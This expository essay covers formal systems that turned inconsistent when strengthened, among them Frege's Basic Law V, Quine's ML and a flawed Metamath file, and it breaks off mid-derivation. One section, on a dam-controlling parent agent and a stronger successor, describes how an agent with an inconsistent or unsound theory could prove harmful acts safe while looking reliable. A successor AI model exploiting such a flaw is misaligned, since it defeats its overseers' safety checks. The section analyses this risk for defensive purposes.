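# Formal systems that became inconsistent when strengthened, and how to judge a stronger successor

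## What consistency is and why axioms get added

A formal system, also called a theory, consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all exact enough that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. Mathematicians use formal systems to state what they assume, and engineers use them to verify software. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction. Strengthening a theory means adding an axiom or a rule so that it proves more. The stronger theory may be inconsistent and prove every statement, including false ones.

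Even very good logicians have proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent. Richard Zach's *Famous logicians and their inconsistent theories* lists about ten cases, including Gottlob Frege's Basic Law V, the first edition of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 and William Reinhardt's axiom for set theory. Anyone who lets a machine act on what it can prove faces the same risk when deciding whether to accept a successor with stronger axioms. Judging such a successor requires a few notions from logic.

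### Proofs, contradictions and truth

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, if 0 meets a condition that PA's language can express, and n + 1 meets it whenever n does, then every number meets it. PA has infinitely many axioms because each condition has its own induction axiom, but it still counts as a formal system because a machine can check whether a given line is an axiom. ZF (Zermelo-Fraenkel) is the standard theory of sets, and ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, ZFC is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. A proof in any of these theories is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

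A proof checker applies the rules as written, which may not be the rules their author had in mind. Zach describes a computer-verified proof of 0 = 1 that Patrick Brosnan obtained from a version of PA written by Robert Solovay, a leading set theorist, for the proof checker Metamath. One axiom in Solovay's file defined "less than" by saying that x < y exactly when there is a z such that y = x + z′, where z′ is the number after z. This definition is correct, but Metamath requires the author of a file to forbid certain substitutions explicitly, and this file did not forbid substituting z for y. That substitution turns the axiom into "x < z exactly when there is a z such that z = x + z′". No number equals itself plus one plus something, so no number is less than any other, which contradicts 0 < 1, a consequence of the original axiom. PA itself was unaffected, and adding one restriction fixed the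 file.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a logic textbook, gives three definitions of consistency. A theory is consistent if there is no sentence A for which it proves both A and not-A, if it does not prove some fixed absurdity such as 0 ≠ 0, or if there is at least one sentence it does not prove. These definitions are equivalent in classical logic. The third rules out contradictions, although it looks much weaker than the others, because a theory that proves both A and not-A proves every sentence, by an argument logicians have known since the twelfth century.

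1. A or B. (The theory proves A, and "A or B" follows from A.)
2. Not A. (The theory proves this as well.)
3. B. (One of the two holds by line 1, and by line 2 it is not A.)

Logicians call this explosion. Since B was arbitrary, the same three lines also prove not-B. A contradiction about enormous infinite sets therefore lets the theory prove unrelated falsehoods, such as that 7 is even. Intuitionistic logic, the stricter logic of constructive mathematics, allows the inference too. Paraconsistent logics block it, usually by giving up the step to line 3, but using one does not guarantee that a theory avoids proving everything. Newton da Costa built set theories on such logics in the 1960s, hoping they could contain Russell's paradox without proving everything. As Zach reports, Arruda showed in 1985 that some of them proved everything anyway.

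Users of a theory want it to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Consistency is a weaker property. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The simplest example comes from Kurt Gödel's work on what theories can prove about themselves.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers, and a theory of arithmetic can state facts about proofs. For a theory T, the sentence Con(T) states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. Such a claim can be restated as one about whether a particular machine halts. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on the social network Mathstodon, quotes an account of a computing machine with 192 states that halts if and only if New Foundations,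 a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. A contributor to a project on very small programs found the machine in November 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. If the machine halted, that would show that New Foundations is inconsistent, but running it for any finite time without a halt can't show that the theory is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if it contains elementary arithmetic and a machine can recognise its axioms.

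No reasonable theory can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, a theory's proof of its own consistency would therefore reassure nobody. The more serious loss is to David Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories such as ZFC consistent by weak and uncontroversial means. Whatever PA proves, ZFC also proves, after translation into the language of sets. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), so neither does PA or any other weaker theory.

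Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but wrong. The theory is PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the theorem rules out. The theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one, yet for each particular number it also proves that the number is not the code of such a contradiction.

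A theory of arithmetic T cannot express "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence of its own language, because it cannot define truth for that language. It can instead express the claim as a list of axioms, one for each sentence A, of the form "if T proves A, then A." Logicians call this list the soundness schema, or reflection principle. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that, for a theory T of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when T proves A.

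So a theory T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when T already proves A. PA proves that if PA proves 7 to be prime, then 7 is prime, but only because PA proves that 7 is prime. Gödel's theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. A consistent T does not prove 0 = 1, so it does not prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is another way of writing Con(T).

Someone who believes that a theory is sound can add statements it cannot prove, such as the statement that it is consistent. Someone who accepts ZFC can adopt Con(ZFC) as a new axiom, then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on into the transfinite. If ZFC is sound, every theory in this series is sound. But a theory that is merely consistent can become inconsistent when its consistency statement is added. For example, the theory that consists of PA and the axiom that PA is inconsistent is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency,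 so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction.

### Relative consistency

Since an absolute proof of consistency is out of reach, logicians settle for relative consistency proofs, which show that one theory is consistent if another is. The usual method is interpretation, in which one defines the basic notions of a theory S inside a theory T so that every theorem of S becomes a theorem of T. A contradiction in S would then become a contradiction in T, so if T is consistent, S is too. The definitions need not be natural. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can interpret a simple theory of ancestors in arithmetic, although ancestors are not numbers.

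New Foundations is a current case. Its consistency was in doubt for decades, while a variant called NFU, which admits objects that are not sets, looked much safer. theHigherGeometer quotes an account of a proof that NFU with an axiom of infinity can interpret New Foundations. GPT-6 Astra found the idea, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into a proof that the proof assistant Lean checks. NFU with infinity is consistent exactly if a plain theory of types with infinity is. That theory sorts its objects into levels: individuals, sets of individuals, sets of those sets and so on. By these results, a contradiction in New Foundations would imply one in this far more ordinary theory.

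How much a proof of this sort reassures depends on how much one trusts the theory in which it is carried out. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) proved that ZF is consistent, working in the type theory that underlies Lean with the law of excluded middle as the only extra assumption, and formalized the proof. The proof is unconditional, but by Gödel's theorem it has to use something that ZF does not prove, and a sceptic about ZF will ask why the type theory deserves more confidence. Logicians had expected the type theory to be much weaker than ZF without an axiom of choice or some similar device for turning a relation into a function. Carneiro showed that it is not, which means that experts can misjudge the strength of a set of axioms even when they know every axiom in it.

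### What a new axiom buys

The obvious gain from adding axioms is new theorems, and some of these are about ordinary whole numbers. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1; next replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1; and so on. Starting from 4, the sequence runs 4, 26, 41, 60, and keeps growing for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this, which means that PA cannot prove that a certain simple program always stops. ZFC has similar gaps. Analysts asked for decades whether every set of real numbers in a certain definable class, the projective sets, has a well-defined size (is Lebesgue measurable). If ZFC is consistent, it does not settle the question. Axioms asserting the existence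 of certain extremely large infinite sets, the Woodin cardinals, do prove that every projective set is measurable.

A new axiom can also shorten proofs of things that the old theory already proves. For example, one can construct a sentence that states that it has no proof in PA of fewer than a googolplex of symbols. PA proves it by checking that no shorter text is a proof of it, which takes more than a googolplex of symbols. If PA is consistent, every PA proof of the sentence has at least a googolplex of symbols. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom allows a short proof. If PA had a proof of the sentence below the limit, it would both prove and refute the sentence, so the consistency of PA implies that no such proof exists. Gödel claimed in 1936 that something similar holds between each order of arithmetic and the next (numbers, then sets of numbers, then sets of those), with no computable limit on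 the saving, but he never published a proof. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Mostowski in 1952 and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved it for length in symbols. The first publicly known proof for the number of steps, which is what Gödel had in mind, came from Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

### A parent and its successor

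Suppose an agent, the parent, runs the gates of a dam and acts only when it has a proof in its theory T that the act is safe. "Safe" stands for a precise sentence about the gates, the control program and a model of the river. Someone offers the parent a successor that follows the same rule but reasons in a stronger theory, T with an additional axiom. The successor could benefit from both gains. It could use a good control program that the parent might have to leave unused, either because T does not prove that the program always stops or because the proof in T is too long to find.

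If the stronger theory is inconsistent, however, the successor's rule forbids nothing. Suppose the theory proves both a sentence A and its negation, not-A. Because it proves A, it also proves "A, or opening every gate during a flood is safe". Together with not-A, this proves that opening every gate during a flood is safe. A proof checker will correctly accept this proof. The theory also proves that the act is unsafe, but the rule requires only a proof of safety.

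Whether the successor causes harm depends on whether its search for proofs reaches the contradiction. Until then it may behave exactly as a good successor would, so a clean record is only limited evidence that it is safe. Its incentives also push it toward the contradiction. If it looks for a safety proof for the most profitable act available and the act is safe, it will find a proof that doesn't need the faulty axiom. If the act is unsafe, the only proofs available depend on that axiom, and the harder the successor searches, the more likely it is to find one. Once it has the contradiction, it can prove any further act safe in three lines.

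A successor's errors are harder to notice when its theory is consistent but unsound, because the theory proves false statements without ever proving a contradiction. For example, a gate might be built to close only if a program searching through the proofs in PA finds a contradiction. A successor that reasons from PA and the axiom that PA is inconsistent can prove that the gate will close, but if PA is consistent, the gate will stay open forever.

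By Gödel's theorem, the parent theory T cannot prove the consistency of any theory that includes T, unless T is itself inconsistent. Löb's theorem poses a problem even for a successor with exactly the same axioms. The decision to accept a successor therefore has to rest on other evidence, some of which is much easier to get than the rest. The following five questions, asked in order, help gather that evidence.

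1. What kind of addition is it? Con(T) and the soundness schema for T spell out a trust in T that anyone who relies on T has already given; if T is sound, they are true. An axiom that brings in new objects has no such backing. Comprehension principles, which make a condition determine a set, class or concept, are of this kind, and so are axioms for very large infinite sets.

2. Does it match a known contradiction? The classic contradictions have recognisable ingredients, such as a collection of everything of some kind that counts as one more thing of that kind, or an impredicative definition, which picks out an object by referring to a totality that contains it. Many harmless axioms share these features, so a resemblance is a reason to try to carry the old derivation through in the new theory, and to find the exact step where it breaks down.

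3. What consistency proof exists, and from which theory? A proof that the stronger theory is consistent if T is settles the matter of consistency for anyone who accepts T. One that starts from a still stronger theory helps only those who have some independent reason to believe in that theory.

4. How hard has anyone searched for a contradiction? Many additions, Con(T) among them, are strong enough that T cannot supply a relative consistency proof, and then failed attempts at refutation make up a large part of the evidence. Ten years of work by people who wanted to break an axiom count for more than fifty years in which nobody used it.

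5. What would an error cost? A set theorist who explores an axiom that turns out contradictory has to withdraw some papers, and has learned something. An operator who has handed the dam to a successor with the same axiom may not get the chance to withdraw anything.

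## Frege's Basic Law V: an object for every concept

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who founded modern logic, wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. In *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic), published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, he derived the laws of number from a few axioms and wrote out every step. One of the axioms, Basic Law V, made his system inconsistent.

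### The law and Frege's doubts about it

Frege distinguished objects from concepts. A concept such as "is a prime number" holds of some objects and not of others, and the objects it holds of fall under it. Every concept F also has an extension, which is itself an object and is much like the set of things that fall under F. Basic Law V states when two extensions are the same:

The extension of F is identical to the extension of G exactly when F and G hold of the same things.

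The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) gives the example of the concepts "makes 5 when added to 4" and "makes 5 when added to 2²". The number 1 is the only object that falls under each, so they have the same extension. Frege stated the law for all functions, including concepts, which he treated as functions whose values are true and false. The version for concepts is enough to derive the contradiction.

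Frege needed extensions because he thought numbers are objects. The same body of soldiers is one army, 5 divisions or 25 regiments, so a number belongs to a concept (division, regiment) and not to the soldiers. But a concept is not an object. Frege therefore took the number of Fs to be, roughly, the extension that contains everything equinumerous with F. Two concepts are equinumerous if the things that fall under one can be matched one-to-one with the things that fall under the other. The number 2 is then the extension that contains all the pairs.

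Before anyone had objected to the law, Frege predicted in his 1893 foreword that any dispute would concern extensions. The foreword appears in English in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960). He wrote, "I hold that it is purely logical", and added that readers at least knew which point had to be decided. He was not very worried. He argued that such an edifice could hardly stand on an unsound base, and he was sure that nobody would derive obvious falsehoods from his premises. In 1903, with the contradiction known, he wrote that he had always recognized that the law lacked the self-evidence of the other axioms, and that he would gladly have done without it if he had known of a substitute. The foreword had predicted a dispute but had not conceded this weakness. Still, he had singled out the right axiom nine years early, and he kept it because his definition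 of number depended on it.

### Russell's contradiction

Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume was already in press, and asked about the predicate "is a predicate that cannot be predicated of itself". The *Translators' Introduction* (2013) to the complete English edition points out that this is not well formed in Frege's system, where a concept of this kind cannot be applied to a concept. Frege gave the correct version in his reply, which asks whether a concept holds of its own extension. This question is well formed because every concept has an extension and an extension is an object.

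Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under".

1. An object x falls under R exactly when there is a concept F such that x is the extension of F and x does not fall under F. (This is the definition of R.)
2. R has an extension. Call it r.
3. Suppose that r does not fall under R. Then there is a concept, namely R itself, that has r as its extension and that r does not fall under. By line 1, r falls under R, contrary to the supposition.
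4. So r falls under R.
5. By line 1, there is a concept F such that r is the extension of F and r does not fall under F.
6. F and R have the same extension, r. By Basic Law V, they hold of the same things.
7. Since r does not fall under F, it does not fall under R. This contradicts line 4.

Line 6 uses only the left-to-right half of the law, which says that if two concepts have the same extension, they hold of the same things. The other half, which says that concepts that hold of the same things have the same extension, is not used, and Frege kept it.

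The other ingredient is impredicative comprehension. Line 1 assumes that the condition on x determines a concept. The condition refers to "some concept", and line 3 counts R itself among the concepts in question. Frege had no comprehension axiom, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule of substitution had the same effect because it let him replace a concept variable in a theorem with any formula. A reader who examined only the axioms would therefore have found Basic Law V and missed comprehension. Line 2 also came without an axiom, because the notation provides a name for the extension of any concept, and ordinary logic lets us infer that whatever has a name exists.

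Comprehension is consistent on its own, since all its instances are true in a world with one object and two concepts, one that holds of the object and one that doesn't. Adding Basic Law V makes the system inconsistent, because the law requires a separate object for each concept.

### Why the extensions do not fit

Suppose there are exactly three objects. A concept either holds or fails to hold of each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 concepts. Basic Law V requires eight different extensions, but extensions are objects, and there are only three. The same problem arises with any number n of objects, because there are 2ⁿ concepts and 2ⁿ is always greater than n.

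The law would fail even if there were infinitely many objects. Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that no collection, finite or infinite, has as many members as it has subcollections. The proof is essentially the seven lines above, with an arbitrary assignment of objects to concepts in place of extensions. Frege himself proved a version of this without using extensions, in the appendix to his second volume. He showed that however one assigns an object to every concept, some two concepts receive the same object even though only one of them is true of it. Rewording the definition of "extension" therefore can't make the law consistent.

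The count depends on there being a concept for every way of dividing up the objects. A formal system guarantees only the concepts that its comprehension principle provides. If that principle is weak, there may be few enough concepts for each to have its own object, provided there are infinitely many objects. Every consistent version of Basic Law V with full-strength extensions relies on this.

### Frege's repair

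In the appendix Frege considered treating extensions as improper objects, which could not serve as arguments of every function. He rejected this because it led to incalculably many types, a consequence Russell later accepted in his theory of types. Frege also considered treating names of classes as only parts of longer signs. The numeral 2 would then have no meaning of its own, and general laws about numbers would be lost.

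He chose to amend the law instead. The contradiction in Russell's argument concerns a single object, the extension itself, so Frege exempted it. Under the new law, V′, two concepts have the same extension exactly when they agree about every object other than their extensions. This stops the derivation at line 6. F and R still share the extension r, but this now implies only that they agree about everything except r, while line 7 requires them to agree about r. Frege thought that many theorems would need an extra condition, expected no essential difficulty, and noted that all his results would have to be rechecked.

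Even with this exception, V′ works only if there is exactly one object, and arithmetic needs infinitely many. Concepts that share an extension can differ only about that extension, so at most two can share it, one that holds of it and one that does not. Three objects can therefore serve as extensions for at most six concepts, but there are eight. With two objects, a and b, there are four concepts and four places, but the arrangement still fails. The two concepts that share a must differ only about a. If they are the concept that holds of nothing and the concept that holds of a alone, the remaining two are the concept that holds of b alone and the concept that holds of both. These also differ only about a, so they cannot share b. Choosing the other pair for a fails in the same way. With infinitely many objects, allowing two concepts per object provides no more places than allowing one, so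 Cantor's theorem still rules out an extension for every concept.

In 1938 the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski formally derived "a = b", for arbitrary a and b, from Frege's amended system. Besler, Miszczyński and Sitek published his two-page manuscript of the proof in *Frege's Way Out* (2024). The proof uses the unit class of an object, which is the extension of the concept "is identical to that object". Frege's exception covers the extension of a concept but not the unit class of that extension, so a variant of Russell's argument still works. Leśniewski considered the concept "is not the unit class of the extension of any concept it falls under". He first derived that nothing falls under this concept, and eventually that every object is identical to the concept's extension, which means there is only one object.

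Leśniewski died in 1939, and his notes burned in the Warsaw Uprising. In 1949 his student Bolesław Sobociński began publishing a reconstruction from memory. As Besler and colleagues recount, W. V. Quine and Peter Geach then made the result widely known in papers of 1955 and 1956, which present a general version of the reasoning in more familiar notation. Frege may have seen the problem before all of them. The *Translators' Introduction* suggests that he noticed it some time after 1906, and he never published a third volume.

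V′ also fails to block a version of the Liar, the sentence that states its own untruth, which Cook constructed inside Frege's system in *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System*. The construction uses the part of Basic Law V that Frege blamed for Russell's paradox. Frege had tested V′ on the derivation he knew, which was the only one it was certain to block.

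### What remains if comprehension is weakened

The alternative is to keep Basic Law V and limit the concepts. The most drastic limit is to drop quantification over concepts. No formula can then contain "some concept" or "every concept", so R cannot be defined. The law becomes a list of axioms, one for each pair of formulas. Terence Parsons proved this first-order fragment consistent in 1987.

Richard Heck showed in 1996 that Basic Law V is consistent with predicative comprehension. Under this restriction, formulas may quantify over concepts, but a formula that does so cannot be used to define a concept, which excludes R. Heck's system can interpret Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of numbers without induction. Ferreira (2002) took a variant in which concepts come in levels and added a principle about concepts that hold of only finitely many things. The resulting system is consistent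 and can interpret Peano arithmetic.

Heck also conjectured that a slightly stronger form of comprehension would bring the contradiction back. This form admits conditions that can be written in two equivalent ways, one beginning "for some concept" and the other "for every concept", with no further quantification over concepts. Heck's conjecture was wrong, since Wehmeier (1999) proved a theory of this kind consistent in *Consistent fragments of grundgesetze and the existence of non-logical objects*.

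His theory also proves that infinitely many objects are not extensions. There must be at least one, because if every object were an extension, "x is the extension of some concept it does not fall under" would be equivalent to "x does not fall under any concept whose extension it is". The condition would then have both forms, so R would exist and the seven-line derivation of the contradiction would work. Frege would not have welcomed these extra objects, since he wanted to use only objects that logic alone supplies. The theory cannot be strengthened much further in this direction, because if a condition may begin with "for some concept" without having an equivalent in the other form, R exists and the system is inconsistent.

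A form of the law holds even in standard set theory. In *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, Hamkins (2023) showed how to assign a set to every class that a formula defines, so that ZF proves Basic Law V for each pair of such classes. Russell's argument does not apply, because ZF has no single formula for "x falls under the class whose extension is y" that covers all these classes.

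### Hume's Principle

Hume's Principle, named after a remark by David Hume, is a better replacement for Basic Law V in Frege's arithmetic. It states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired one to one. Frege derived the principle from Basic Law V, then derived the axioms of arithmetic from the principle. Charles Parsons noticed in 1965 that the principle suffices for arithmetic in second-order logic, which quantifies over concepts as well as objects. Crispin Wright carried out most of the proof in 1983, and in 1993 Heck showed that Frege had made no essential use of Basic Law V after deriving Hume's Principle.

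Most of Frege's system rested on Hume's Principle, so its long run of correct theorems hardly tested Basic Law V. This weakens his argument that an unsound base could not support such a system. Successful proofs support an axiom only to the extent that they depend on it.

The counting argument does not rule out Hume's Principle, because many concepts can share a number. Three objects need only four numbers, 0 to 3, but that is still one more than the objects available. The principle fails in every finite world for the same reason, but it holds in an infinite one. Let the objects be 0, 1, 2 and so on. If exactly n things fall under a concept, assign it the object n + 1, and if infinitely many do, assign it 0. Any two infinite collections of these objects are equinumerous, so two concepts receive the same object exactly when the concepts are equinumerous. The object 1 serves as the number zero,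 which is odd but harmless.

Several logicians independently found models of this kind. In 1987, George Boolos used one to show that Hume's Principle with second-order logic is consistent if and only if second-order arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers and arbitrary sets of them, is consistent. The assignment just given can be defined in second-order arithmetic, which can therefore interpret the principle. Conversely, Frege's proofs derive second-order arithmetic from the principle. Anyone who trusts second-order arithmetic can therefore adopt Hume's Principle without any further risk of contradiction.

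Frege knew Hume's Principle and had rejected it as a foundation. It determines when the number of Fs equals the number of Gs, but not whether the number 2 is Julius Caesar. This gap may be a serious philosophical defect, but it does not make the principle inconsistent.

### Bad company

Hume's Principle and Basic Law V are both abstraction principles, which assign an object to every concept and state that two concepts have the same object exactly when a certain equivalence relation holds between them. Wright and other neo-logicists hold that we can come to know arithmetic by stipulating Hume's Principle as an explanation of the phrase "the number of". Michael Dummett's bad company objection is that Frege had introduced extensions in the same way and ended in contradiction, so the procedure cannot be legitimate in itself.

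Consistency is not enough to make an abstraction principle good, as Ebert and Shapiro explain in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Wright's Nuisance Principle assigns two concepts the same object exactly when only finitely many things fall under one and not the other. In a finite world a single object serves for all concepts, but in an infinite world the principle requires more objects than there are, as Basic Law V does. The principle is therefore consistent, but all its models (the structures in which it is true) are finite, while all models of Hume's Principle are infinite. *The Nuisance Principle in Infinite Settings* (Ebels-Duggan, 2015) shows that the two principles together also formally imply a contradiction, given a modest further assumption about infinite concepts. Requiring compatibility with Hume's Principle would not be enough either. Alan Weir described pairs of principles that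 need much larger worlds, but of incompatible sizes.

The most discouraging example for anyone who hopes for a routine check comes from Heck, who published it in 1992. Take any sentence A of second-order logic that uses only logical vocabulary, and lay down the following principle:

F and G have the same object exactly when either A is true or F and G hold of the same things.

The right-hand side is an equivalence relation whatever A is, so this is a proper abstraction principle. If A is true in some world, all concepts there count as equivalent, so one object serves for them all and the principle holds. If A is false, the principle reduces to Basic Law V, which has no model. The principle therefore has a model exactly when A has one. A also follows from the principle, because assuming A is false leads to Russell's contradiction.

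A mechanical test that sorted abstraction principles into those with models and those without would thus sort arbitrary sentences in the same way. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists even for first-order logic. Their result applies here because replacing the special vocabulary of a first-order sentence with variables and putting "there are relations such that" in front turns it into a sentence in purely logical vocabulary. There is no mechanical test for consistency either. If A states that there is a structure satisfying the axioms of set theory, a principle of this shape looks like a one-line definition but is as risky as set theory.

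Roy Cook recommends a stricter criterion called strong stability, one of several answers to the problem that *Relative Categoricity and Abstraction Principles* (2014) discusses. A principle is strongly stable if it has models of some size and of every larger size, but none smaller. Hume's Principle meets this criterion and the Nuisance Principle does not. However, the criterion concerns all infinite sizes, so anyone who applies it must already trust much of set theory. Heck's construction still rules out a mechanical test for it.

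The difficulty largely disappears if comprehension is weak. *Fragments of Frege's Grundgesetze and Gödel's Constructible Universe* (2014) shows that abstraction principles are consistent with the form of comprehension Wehmeier used, provided the relation on the right-hand side can be proved to be an equivalence relation in a suitable background theory. Basic Law V meets this condition. For someone comparing two proposed systems, the strength of comprehension can therefore matter more than how suspicious the new axiom looks.

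### The check

Frege's case suggests examining an axiom that supplies an object for every concept, property or class by counting how many different objects it requires, first in a world with n objects and then in a world with one object for each natural number. Hume's Principle and Basic Law V both fail in every finite world, so the infinite case is more informative. If the required objects fit there, as the numbers do for Hume's Principle, writing down which object is assigned to each concept may yield a relative consistency proof.

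If there are too many concepts for each to have its own object, the axiom can be consistent only where the system lacks some of those concepts. One then has to check the substitution rules and the notation, as well as the axioms, to find out exactly which conditions determine a concept. The next step is to try to define R and check the seven lines of the argument. If they all hold, the system is inconsistent and the parent must refuse the successor. If a line fails, the question is whether it fails for a general reason, such as a limit on comprehension, or because of an exception written to stop this particular argument. If it fails because of such an exception, one has to repeat the count with the exception in place and try the argument again on nearby objects, such as the unit class of the extension.

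## Quine's Mathematical Logic: classes added to a theory of sets

In 1940, three years after proposing New Foundations (NF), the American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine extended it with a new kind of object, classes, in his textbook *Mathematical Logic*. The resulting system, known as ML, was inconsistent. The contradiction came from a missing restriction in the rule that determines which classes are sets, not from NF itself.

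### New Foundations

NF grew out of the theory of types, in which individuals have type 0, sets of individuals have type 1, and so on. In that theory, "x is a member of y" makes sense only if y is exactly one type above x. This excludes Russell's paradox but makes the theory repetitive. Frege's number 3, the set of all sets with three members, exists separately at every type from 2 upwards, and so does the rest of arithmetic. The axioms are the same at every type, so any theorem about one type is also a theorem about the next. Quine therefore dropped the types from the notation and kept the axioms.

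One axiom of NF is extensionality, which says that sets with the same members are identical. The others are instances of stratified comprehension, which says that the set of all x meeting a condition exists if the condition is stratified. A condition is stratified if one can assign each variable a whole number so that x and y have the same number wherever "x = y" occurs, and y's number is one higher than x's wherever "x is a member of y" occurs.

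The condition "every w that is a member of x is a member of a" passes this test with w numbered 0 and both x and a numbered 1, so NF has a set of all subsets of a. The condition "x is not a member of x" fails because x's number would have to be one higher than itself. "x = x" passes, so NF has a set V that contains everything.

The counting argument that refuted Basic Law V does not refute the universal set V in NF. Every subset of V is a member of V, whereas Cantor's theorem would give V more subsets than members. But Cantor's proof uses the set of all x that are not members of f(x), where f assigns a subset to each x, and this condition is not stratified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations*, NF proves only that a set X has more subsets than there are singletons {x} of its members. It follows that V has more members than there are singletons,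 although every x has exactly one singleton. This is very odd but not contradictory, because the function that takes each x to {x} has no stratified definition and is not a set in NF.

### Why Quine added classes

In NF a natural number is anything that belongs to every set that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. Induction follows from this definition. If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then the set of numbers with the property is one of these sets, so every natural number belongs to it. The argument works only if the numbers with the property form a set. Forster (2026), in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox*, calls this the "fundamental banality" about induction. NF supports induction only for stratified conditions, and even "n is less than 2ⁿ" is not stratified as written.

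Quine had also believed in 1937 that NF easily proves the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite set exists. NF does prove that the empty set, its singleton, the singleton of that and so on all exist. But Holmes points out in *The set-theoretical program of Quine succeeded, but nobody noticed* that the collection of these sets has no stratified definition, so this argument does not show that they form a set.

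Quine designed ML to solve both problems. In ML every condition on sets, stratified or not, determines a class, which contains exactly the sets that meet it. Some classes are themselves sets. The rest, called proper classes, cannot be members of anything. The 1940 edition had this rule for telling them apart:

The class of all x that meet a condition is a set if the condition is stratified and its free variables stand for sets.

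The rule restricted only free variables, those not governed by "every" or "some", so a condition that defined a set could refer to "every class". Quine could then define a natural number as anything that belongs to every *class* that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. This condition is stratified, so the natural numbers form a set. Since every condition determines a class, induction holds for every condition, and the axiom of infinity follows. Forster's best guess is that this result attracted Quine to the rule.

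The rule had less support than the axioms of NF. Quine trusted a stratified condition because it came from an axiom of the theory of types. A condition about all classes has no such origin, since the theory of types has nothing that corresponds to a class with an unstratified definition. Anyone who adopted the rule had to believe that stratification prevents contradictions by itself.

### The Burali-Forti paradox

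A well-ordering is an ordering of a set in which every nonempty subset has a least member. Two well-orderings have the same order type if one can match their members one to one and keep the order. The order types of well-orderings are called ordinals. They begin 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the order type of the natural numbers, then ω + 1. One ordinal is less than another if one can match a well-ordering of the first type, in order, with all the members below some point in a well-ordering of the second.

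The ordinals are well-ordered by size. If they form a set, this well-ordering has an order type, Ω. The ordinals below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, which have order type 3, and it seems that in general the ordinals below any ordinal α have order type α. This principle, which logicians call the counting principle, implies that the ordinals below Ω have order type Ω, the same as all the ordinals. The ordinals would then be order-isomorphic to a proper initial segment of themselves.

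No well-ordering can be matched, in order, with the part of itself below one of its members. Suppose f is such a matching, with the part below a. Then f(a) is below a, so there is a least x for which f(x) is below x. Because f preserves order, f(f(x)) is below f(x). So f also moves f(x) downward, which contradicts the choice of x as the least such member, because f(x) is below x. This is the Burali-Forti paradox, named after the Italian mathematician whose 1897 paper suggested it.

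ZF avoids the paradox by having no set of all ordinals. NF has such a set but does not prove the counting principle, which is not stratified. With the ordered pairs Quine used, an ordering of ordinals has a number one higher than the ordinals in it, and an order type, being a set of orderings, has a number one higher than the orderings. The variable α in "α is the order type of the ordinals below α" would therefore need a number two higher than its own.

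NF does prove a stratified substitute. If we replace each member a of a well-ordering of type α by {{a}}, the result has the same order type as the ordinals below α. This replacement doesn't change the order type of small sets, but it shortens the ordering of all ordinals. The ordinals below Ω therefore have an order type less than Ω, and no contradiction follows.

### The contradiction in ML

In *The Burali-Forti paradox* (1942), Rosser derived the paradox in ML by adapting older derivations by Hobson and by Whitehead and Russell. The steps below follow Forster's modern version. Both Rosser's and Forster's derivations use a stricter notion of well-ordering that ML can express but NF cannot. An ordering of a set is a class-well-ordering if every nonempty sub*class* has a least member, and from here on "ordinal" means the order type of a class-well-ordering.

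1. The condition "x is the order type of a class-well-ordering" is stratified. It speaks of every subclass, but the 1940 rule permits this. So the ordinals form a set.
2. Every nonempty class K of ordinals has a least member. To see this, take any α in K and a class-well-ordering A of type α. Each smaller ordinal in K is the order type of exactly one initial segment of A, so it corresponds to the first point of A after that segment. If there are no such points, α is the least member of K. If there are some, they form a subclass of A. This subclass has a least member, which corresponds to the least ordinal in K.
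3. So the ordering of the ordinals is a class-well-ordering. Its order type, Ω, is an ordinal.
4. The counting principle holds for every ordinal. Otherwise the ordinals for which it fails form a class, and by line 2 there is a least one, α. Let δ be the order type of the ordinals below α.
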